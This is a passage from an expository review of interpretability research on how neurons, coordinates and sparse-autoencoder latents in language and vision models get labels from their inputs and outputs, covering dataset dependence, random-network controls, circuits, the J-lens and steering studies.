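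This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the main reason is local similarity. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences on similar topics, so when a sentence ranks high on a coordinate, its neighbours tend to rank high too. The top ten sentences may then share a topic that has little to do with the coordinate. To test this, the researchers checked whether the top sentences were about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so low that local similarity may be only part of the explanation.

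They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- If the concept is global, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, wherever one starts.
- If it is a dataset-level concept, there is such a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- If it is local, sentences about mathematics form clusters, but no direction leads to more of them.

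Only a global concept would justify an unqualified label for a direction. To look for global concepts, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by their value on a coordinate, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four datasets, although chance would produce this in only about one in 100 million pairs.

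BERT has some global directions, but they don't give each coordinate a simple label. The words involved were mostly very common, and "can" became steadily more or less frequent along 120 of the 768 coordinates, so it doesn't distinguish any one of those coordinates from the others.

### Horses and pool tables

Labels for image networks also depend on the dataset, even when a program assigns them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied network dissection to a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They labelled 123 of its units with each of two annotated image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of those units.

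| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |

Some of the changes are harmless. "Plant" and "potted plant" differ only in detail, and Ramaswamy and colleagues also count "runway" and "airplane" as a match. "Pool table" and "horse" are much harder to reconcile.

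If unit 239 detected both pool tables and horses, "horse" should also get a reasonable score on ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked units like this one and found that the label from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04, the normal threshold for calling a unit a detector. Perhaps the unit responds to some shape or texture that pool tables have in one dataset and horses have in the other. Neither dataset would have a label for that feature, so the method would return the nearest available concept.

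The two collections also differ in how common each thing is. Dogs, for instance, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. This affects the scores directly, because intersection over union is computed from areas summed over the whole dataset. Suppose a unit fires on all the dogs in a dataset and on an equal area of carpet. Its score for "dog" is 0.5. If we remove nine tenths of the dogs and leave the carpet, the score falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, although the unit responds to each remaining dog exactly as before.

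Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble those the network was trained on. This is a sensible way to learn what a unit does with such images, but it doesn't show what the unit would do with different ones.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can fit a dimension very well even when the underlying model has not been trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of the same models with random weights. A larger language model described each of 100 sampled latents per SAE, based on the text that activated that latent. The researchers then gave the larger model each description and new examples with some tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

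In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of latents from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. In the smallest, the trained version did better. As a control, they replaced each token's usual starting vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. Random weights, by contrast, preserve much of the input's structure. The word "river" still produces similar activity each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for it.

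The label "river" would then accurately describe when the latent is active. But a network with random weights can't do anything useful with rivers. On Shea's account of content, the latent wouldn't represent rivers, because the network has no task function for it to serve. A high score shows that a description fits the activations, but the network may still not have learned the concept.

The descriptions did differ between random and trained networks. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Labels such as "legal argument" are therefore harder to dismiss than labels such as "the word 'court'", but an average score over many latents doesn't show this difference.

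*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds that several axes of its representations correlate with whether a review was positive. This case is easy to handle, since 200 tests at the usual 5% level should give about ten false positives, and a standard correction would remove them.

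A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance from the same random network, presumably because random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains. This above-chance accuracy is a real effect, so correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove it. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained network adds. It describes this as a minimum test, because several incompatible explanations may beat the random copy equally well.

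### The return to neurons

Researchers gave up on neurons partly because explanations of them changed with the dataset, as Shone and Dunlap note in their study of what neurons add to the output. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up too soon.

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that together account for some behaviour. One of their tasks was to choose the right verb after a subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They measured by how much Llama 3.1 8B preferred the correct form, then set everything outside a proposed circuit to its average value and measured again. If m is the size of the preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

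(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the whole model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every candidate component has its average value. If the whole model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone has 3.6 and the fully ablated model has 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left everything else in place, which should destroy the preference. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of SAE latents were no smaller.

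Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of its hidden neurons. Using the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Bolukbasi and colleagues also studied output coordinates, so the illusion they found may be worse there than inside the MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such a difference. The residual stream needs much more compression, while superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. This argument is based partly on small artificial models, and it predicts what happens in real ones rather than measuring it.

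A small circuit is useful for explanation only if we can label its parts. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. Other researchers had already described each neuron automatically, by generating 20 candidate descriptions with a language model and keeping the one that best predicted when the neuron fires. Arora's team picked out 23 neurons by hand and sorted them into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they changed a group's activations, the answer usually changed in a way that fit the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Only changes to the "state" group left the top answer the same.

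This suggests that a label based on inputs can predict a neuron's effects. But the team chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions seemed meaningful, so we can infer little about the other 234 from the success rate. The researchers tested one neuron more broadly, varying its strength on 50 questions. Its description was the word "is" in discussions of state capitals. In most of the questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron evidently has a consistent role across these questions, though all 50 had the same form.

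### Offshoots

In the essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model. Cammarata attributes much of the improvement to better tools and newer architectures.

With improved methods, Cammarata found that the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes, according to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the essay. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats also activate it, while round things reduce its activation. If this is right, the neuron had one content all along, and "cat or car" was a poor description of it. Someone who believes in fixed contents would expect polysemantic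 neurons to turn out this way.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response spreads during training from one input to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Each step makes sense, but the result can be described only by listing the inputs or recounting the steps.

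Recursive generalization would itself make labels depend on the dataset, because each dataset would show a different branch of the generalization. Someone looking at home-improvement guides would label this neuron "do it yourself", but might choose "iy" after looking at a list of unusual spellings. Cammarata may be right that the branches belong together for a good reason, but most datasets would still give a misleading label.

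The 90% figure also depends on how many of the weaker activations are counted. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related offshoots. Some other apparent exceptions arose because a tool used only the preceding text, when the next word was "boat". The essay calls its thesis a working hypothesis and a single score only a rough guide.

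*NeuronScope* (2026) gives a neuron several labels from the start. It sorts the texts that activate the neuron into clusters and describes each cluster separately. The same neuron might get one label for expressions of cause and another for a use of prepositions. This avoids forcing unrelated texts under one label, but the method can only find clusters that are present in the dataset.

### Three tests of a description

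Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire start from a neuron's connections rather than from the texts that activate it most strongly. They take many occasions when a neuron fires, trace which earlier neurons activated it and which later neurons used its output, and group occasions with similar connections into modes. Two texts with nothing obvious in common belong to the same mode if the neuron's connections are similar in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

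Researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each one. The researchers then tested these descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, which makes an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a label as broad as "American states" would still distinguish its passages from most random ones. A judge with a high score can also raise many false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when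 it fires and when it doesn't, only about 2% of the passages that the judge picks out from ordinary text will contain a real activation.

The simulation test requires much more precision. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's value at each token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers ablate the neuron, put the predicted values in its place, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

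share recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with predicted values) / (loss after ablation − lowest loss that restoring values could achieve)

The result was 73%. For example, if ablation raised the loss to 2.10 and the best possible restoration brought it down to 2.02, the predicted values would bring it to about 2.04. This is better evidence for a description than detection is, because how much a mistake matters depends on the model's later layers. Confusing Colorado with Utah would now lower the score if those layers process the two differently. The score covers only damage that this kind of restoration could repair, so it doesn't mean that the descriptions capture 73% of everything the neurons do.

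For the third test, agents used the labels to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This test comes closest to addressing the problem raised by the BERT study, because the labels had to work outside the dataset that suggested them. It also shows that a huge corpus doesn't reveal a neuron's strongest possible response. However, the labels guided the agents' search, and a search that ignored them might find other text that activates the same neurons strongly.

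Imprecise labels can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons as detectors of harmful text by looking at their top passages, their automatic descriptions and what they add to the output. These neurons generally beat keyword or similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Strong and weak activations

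Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely one can describe it. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its values. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Strong activations matter more partly because an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. An activation of 10 therefore moves the stream 100 times as far as an activation of 0.1.

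Strong activations are also easier to describe than weak ones, because fewer combinations of causes can produce them. Imagine that a Titanic neuron counts how many of five cues are present: a ship, a sinking, an iceberg, the year 1912 and a mention of a film. It can reach 5 in only one way, and any text with all five cues is very likely about the Titanic. It can reach 2 in ten ways, for example with a ship and a film, or with an iceberg and the year 1912. The only short description that covers all ten is one that lists the cues. This fits Cammarata's report that the real Titanic neuron responds weakly to voyages in general.

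The same example suggests why small datasets mislead. In a set of sentences that never mention the Titanic, the neuron's highest activation might be 2 or 3, and a researcher would label the neuron after whatever ships, films or icebergs the set happened to contain. Even the top ten sentences in such a set activate the neuron weakly compared with the strongest examples in all text. A larger corpus is more likely to contain strong activations, for which a single description can work.

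A label based on strong activations may leave out information that weaker ones carry. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several kinds of language model on different datasets and found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also responded to others. Each concept tended to have its own range of activation values, with little overlap between ranges. If a neuron's value is usually about 8 for one concept and about 3 for another, a label based on its top activations describes only the first. The value of 3 matters only if later layers use it, and a list of activating texts can't show whether they do.

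### Counting neurons and sorting tokens

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons one must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed per token rises. This held in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

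| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons, but those circuits only had to preserve a preference between two verb forms. The neurons counted here have to preserve nearly everything the model predicts about ordinary text, so the two results are compatible. A large count doesn't show that any individual label is wrong. But if a model uses 286,000 neurons to process one token, an explanation made up of all their labels would be too long for a person to read, even if every label were perfect.

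The study also reports that the 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With its neurons included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

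Another criticism of these labels concerns neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which look very selective when measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their selectivity came from the sorting rather than from the neurons.

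Suppose a neuron responds to brackets of any kind, but the router sends only computer code to the neuron's expert. The neuron will then fire only on code, and "code" will look like an excellent label. The router restricts the data much as a narrow dataset would, except that the restriction is part of the network. The neuron's own rule is "brackets", although in the working model it fires only on "brackets in code". Either description can be used to predict the model's behaviour, but finding out what the neuron itself has learned requires giving it tokens that the router would normally send elsewhere.

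This doesn't yet show that the descriptions from Tigges and colleagues have the problem. inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. The study also includes a plan to test Cammarata's 90% estimate by labelling neurons. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of results from that test or of a reply from Goodfire.

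### What a wider dataset can fix

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and proposes harder ones. They include random sequences whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail on all of these. They are also where we would most like to have reliable labels, since it's often easy to predict how a model will handle ordinary text just by reading it.

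A wider dataset can correct a label. If researchers added novels to the Quora questions, looked at each source separately and sampled more than the highest values, they would not call coordinate 221 of BERT a detector of song titles. But the new label would still have been tested only on those texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ passages of just ten tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of text cover a negligible part of what a model could receive. Most of those possible passages are gibberish, which makes the gap less serious in practice, but attempts to get around safeguards sometimes use gibberish too.

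So collecting more text extends the range over which we know that a label holds, but the label still depends on the data. If we know the circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drive a Colorado neuron and what drives those, we can predict its response even to a text unlike any in the dataset. The chain eventually reaches the input tokens, which need no interpretation. In the example h = 2q + d, someone who can read the formula doesn't need any example sentences. In a real model, the chain can run through thousands of neurons, and researchers usually have to trace it on particular inputs. A circuit found on one set of texts may therefore leave out a route that only other texts would activate.

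Even if we knew every input that makes a neuron fire, we couldn't always decide on its label. Suppose the Colorado neuron also fires on a string of gibberish. We could broaden the label to include the string, or we could keep "Colorado" and call this a misfire, just as a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Testing the neuron on more text wouldn't settle the choice. If a neuron's content comes from what it did to reduce errors in training, the string is a misfire as long as nothing like it occurred in the training data. On that view, the training data help determine which label is correct, which gives a reason beyond convenience to follow Ramaswamy and colleagues' recommendation to use images similar to those data. A label can then be true of a neuron in general and still be a poor guide to how the neuron will respond to an unfamiliar input.

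## Labels read from what a dimension does to the output

Researchers can also label a neuron by what it adds to the network's computation. The simplest argument for the fixed-content view is that in a frozen transformer each MLP neuron always adds the same vector, whatever text made it fire.

### What a neuron adds

In each layer, the MLP block adds this vector to the residual stream:

Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

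Here x is the vector that the block reads, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a column of a weight matrix called the down projection. The input affects aᵢ but not wᵢ. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, and a neuron adds its output vector whenever the context activates it. In their tests, neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained steering methods did.

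In many recent models, including Llama, the activation is a product of two numbers:

a(x) = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can add either w or −w. The "John" neuron adds −w because its activation is always negative when its gate is open. A neuron whose activation takes both signs adds two opposite vectors and may need a label for each.

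The argument for fixed meaning then goes like this:

1. A neuron adds its activation times w to the residual stream.
2. If the weights are frozen, w is fixed.
3. So, apart from its sign, the neuron adds the same direction whatever job the network is doing.
4. A direction in the residual stream means the same thing wherever it occurs.
5. So what the neuron adds has the same meaning in every job.

The first two premises are facts about the architecture, and the third step follows from them. A researcher's choice of probing task doesn't affect w either. Retraining can change w, so the argument doesn't cover changes in the training task. The fourth premise is the controversial one because it depends on what the later layers do with the vector.

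### Turning a vector into words

Comparing w with a label such as "John" requires translating w into words. A transformer ends by giving each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logits are U·norm(h), where h is the final vector in the residual stream, norm rescales it, and U is a matrix with one row per token. The simplest translation, known as the logit lens, skips the later layers and finds the tokens with the highest values in Uw. This works well for a neuron in the last layer, since little else happens before the output, but it leaves out most of the computation for a neuron in an early layer.

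Shone and Dunlap used a newer tool, the J-lens, that takes the later layers into account. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement behind it: one nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix of typical responses:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The neuron typically promotes the tokens with the highest values in UJw. *jspace-lenses* is a public collection of these matrices for two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the "John" neuron. The Llama matrices come from 1,000 prompts.

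An average can hide differences between contexts. In the earlier example with airports and boats, the same value of h supported "airplane" in one kind of scene and "boat" in the other. If both kinds are equally common, switching h on raises each answer by half a unit on average. A lens based on this average would translate h as half "airplane" and half "boat", although h doesn't have that effect in any scene.

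The J-lens may also work better in some models than in others. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer tested, and the rank reached single digits only at the last. Refitting the lens on 150 sequences made little difference, but that is still far fewer than the 1,000 prompts used to fit the Llama matrices.

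### One neuron, one output

The "John" neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but it adds the same word each time. A neuron could also be polysemantic in its output. If w promoted both "John" and words about volcanoes, the neuron would add both every time it fired with the same sign, and later layers would have to separate them. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is good evidence that most output vectors have a single theme, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that theme the same way every time.

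Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether an output vector means the same thing in different layers. Earlier studies had suggested that the way a model represents a concept changes from one layer to the next, in which case the meaning of w would depend on the layer. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 normally adds "John". One can remove its output there and add the same vector at layer 20. If the two layers use the same code, the model should still favour "John". Otherwise, the vector should do something else or have little effect.

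They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes sense because a vector added at layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it, so it helps if later layers can use it. We wouldn't expect a perfect match, since moving an output to a later layer also means the layers in between no longer receive it.

Shone and Dunlap also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact. So a single neuron's label can be accurate even when that neuron matters little to the answer.

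### The same direction at different strengths

Even a very small network can violate the fourth premise. Let x be the distance along some direction, and suppose a later layer computes

p = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

q = ReLU(x − 1)

When x is 1, p is 1 and q is 0. When x is 2, p is 0 and q is 1. If p supports one answer and q supports another, doubling the strength x changes the answer, although the direction is the same.

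Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found directions like this in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward any of four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

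Hewitt argues that these vectors, though found by an optimiser, are no less natural than the ones researchers usually use, such as SAE directions or differences between average activations, and invites critics who call them artificial to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This is a fair reply to people who choose their own steering vectors. It is weaker against the argument about neurons, because a neuron's output vector comes from the network's training, which was not aimed at producing such odd behaviour. Hewitt also grants that some directions may really be linear.

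But *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in a neuron. A later layer could in principle treat weak and strong outputs as different signals. Hewitt's experiment shows that a fixed w doesn't rule this out, so we have to measure what the later layers do.

### A cloud of effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made such measurements for SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. A latent, like a neuron, contributes a fixed direction. Latent j adds zⱼdⱼ, its activation times its direction, to r, the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream. If we remove latent j, all the other terms stay the same, so r changes by exactly −zⱼdⱼ. The size of this change depends on the context, but its direction doesn't.

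Now let F be everything that the later layers do to this vector in a particular context, up to the logits. The change in the logits is

Δ = F(r − zⱼdⱼ) − F(r)

The effects can point in different directions in different contexts because F doesn't always multiply its input by the same matrix. Attention combines the vector with information from the rest of the prompt, later neurons switch on or off depending on their other inputs, and the final rescaling depends on the size of the whole vector. With a fixed matrix M, Δ would be −zⱼMdⱼ, and the effects would all point the same way. For F, a small change gives a Δ of approximately −zⱼUJ_c dⱼ, where J_c is the matrix of responses in context c. The J-lens averages these matrices over many contexts, while Hoang and colleagues looked at how much the effects differ between contexts.

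They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and three kinds of SAE trained on its residual stream after layer 12, with about 65,000 latents each. For each latent they studied, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from each, and recorded the effect Δ for the next token. They then scaled each effect to length 1 and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of effects from the same latent. The cosine is 1 for effects in the same direction, 0 for effects at right angles and −1 for opposite effects. They counted a latent as having one consistent direction if its average was at least 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

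If a latent failed this test, they checked for other patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but point in both directions, fall into a few clusters, or stay within a few dimensions. They classed effects that spread over many dimensions as diffuse. Some sets of effects fitted none of these descriptions.

### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the effects to depend on the kind of information a latent carries. A value-like latent is tied to something fixed, such as the fact that Paris is in France, while a pointer-like latent is tied to an operation, such as copying, that can apply to any word. The names come from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where the value is stored.

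They looked for pointer-like latents with four tasks:

- In the copying task, the model sees a list of random words. Part of the list then occurs again, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In the second task, certain pairs of words have an arbitrary label. For example, the answer is "find" whenever a list contains both "produce" and "smell".
- The third uses rules with invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
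- The fourth is translation from a few examples, which is a mixed case because the model also needs to know the vocabulary.

The model answered all 50,000 examples in each task correctly. Hoang and colleagues selected latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples and that met a similar requirement within the groups of related prompts. Removing these latents lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 points across the 12 combinations of task and SAE. In one SAE, removing the nine latents selected for the word-pair task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average.

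The search produced 239 pointer-like latents, 57 of them from the translation task. A latent selected by more than one task is counted once for each. Only 80 of the 239 had an effect that fitted any category. Of these effects, 74 were diffuse, three stayed within a few dimensions, and three had one consistent direction.

The value-like latents were chosen using questions about cities from RAVEL. The criterion was that a latent helps to change a city's country without changing its language or continent. The table includes only latents with at least eight usable contexts.

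| Kind of SAE | Value-like latents with enough data | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Other or unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,772 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 452 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 762 |

Value-like latents were no more likely than pointer-like ones to have a single direction. The shares were about 0.2% (25 of 10,632) and 1.3% (3 of 239), though three cases are too few to show a reliable difference. However, about 19% of the value-like latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, depending on the grammar and phrasing.

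The value-like group probably includes latents that don't fit its name. In the ReLU SAE, the selection initially picked out 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is very unlikely that all of them are about countries. If many of them have little to do with the question, it isn't surprising that removing them has scattered effects.

### Whether an operation can be a meaning

Hoang and colleagues point out that copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. One could therefore argue that a pointer-like latent has a fixed meaning, but that this meaning is an operation, such as copying, rather than a topic.

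The label "copy the word that came next last time" can predict a latent's effects even when they point in different directions. Suppose the latent has activation s, and a later attention head multiplies s by a vector t for the word to be copied. Removing the latent then changes the output by −s·t, which lowers the score for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another. If the two words' vectors are at right angles, the cosine between these effects is 0. Over many words, the effects would be spread across many directions. A latent used for copying needs to have different effects in different prompts because the word to be copied changes.

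So diffuse effects alone don't show that a latent's meaning changes with the job, but they do rule out labels that name a fixed set of output words. Similarly, the loop counter discussed earlier can have a constant role without a constant link to any topic.

A good operational label has to predict the effect in a new prompt. A label such as "does what the prompt requires" would fit almost any set of effects, so it would explain nothing. Removing a copying latent, for example, should lower the score of the word that the model ought to copy and affect other words less. Hoang and colleagues removed all the selected latents together, so the accuracy results support this prediction for groups of latents but don't establish it for each one.

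The selection method also doesn't rule out other labels. A latent that is active before nearly every answer might respond to the format of the prompt, such as signs that a one-word answer comes next. In the TopK SAE, four of the five latents selected for copying were also among the nine selected for the word-pair task. This overlap could arise because both tasks use the same operation, such as finding a match earlier in the prompt, or because their prompts have a similar layout. None of the latents selected for these tasks was in the corresponding value-like group.

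### Why the two studies can both be right

The results for neurons and latents are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies address different questions. Neurons almost never contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and latents almost never have the same effect twice. Both can easily be true of one dimension.

Suppose that removing a certain dimension always lowers the logit for "John" by 1. It also changes some other logits, which are different in each context and have a combined length of 1. Each effect then has a length of √2, and the cosine between any two is

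1 / (√2 × √2) = ½

This dimension fails the 0.80 test, although the label "John" correctly describes part of its effect in every context. More generally, if a share p of each effect's squared length is the same every time and the rest is unrelated, the average cosine between effects is p. To pass, a latent must therefore keep at least 80% of its squared effect the same across contexts, measured over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. That requirement is reasonable for steering a model without side effects, but too strict for testing whether a label is true.

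The J-lens has the opposite weakness. It averages over contexts, which removes the unrelated changes and leaves "John", as we want here. But a vector that promotes "John" in only a tenth of contexts and has scattered effects in the rest could also give a clean "John" reading. So the 1% result is compatible with neurons' effects varying a good deal from one context to another.

The studies also differ in model size, since Shone and Dunlap's "John" example comes from a model about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B. The J-lens includes effects on later tokens, while Hoang and colleagues measured only effects on the next token. Hoang and colleagues also compared latents at the end of the network, and they acknowledge that an effect that is diffuse there may be much simpler closer to the latent. Tigges and colleagues looked closer to each neuron, at the components that drive it and those that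 use its output, and found that most neurons have one main role. Applying both measures to the same neurons would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### Latents that detect and latents that drive

How well an effect matches a label also depends on where in the network the dimension is. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mostly detect something in the text, from output features, which mostly promote particular words. For each latent, they first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that best match its direction. They then calculate two scores:

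- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also on this list.
- The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A latent in layer 8 of one model has a list of variants of the word "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it a little has no visible effect on a story, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

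The latent labeled "primary" may make "school" more likely because it carries the information that the last word was "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word. In that case, the label from the inputs explains the effect, as long as we know what the later layers do with the information. A label based only on the effect, such as "school", would miss that the latent responds to "primary".

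Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of the layers, input scores were mostly high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In between, both scores were low. Latents rarely scored high on both.

Hoang and colleagues studied effects at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about halfway through its 26 layers. Output scores are still low at that depth, so one wouldn't expect many latents there to promote a fixed set of words. Latents near the end of the network might have far more consistent effects.

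Choosing latents by their output scores also improved steering. The researchers generated texts of up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens came from the latent's list. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing latents at random made no significant difference. Part of this improvement is expected, because the same list defines both the output score and the measure of success. On AxBench, a more independent benchmark, selecting latents by output score raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075.

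### Descriptions written from effects

If a dimension's inputs and effects can suggest different labels, a full description should probably cover both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore tests how well a description fits the inputs that activate a dimension and how well it fits the effect of changing that dimension on the output. It compares the usual method, which describes the texts that activate a dimension most strongly, with two methods that start from the output. Combinations of all three methods did best on both tests.

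The descriptions based on outputs were often more abstract versions of those based on inputs. In some cases, combining the two suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone. For example, one could describe the latent for "primary" as a signal that the last word was "primary" and that a word such as "school" may follow.

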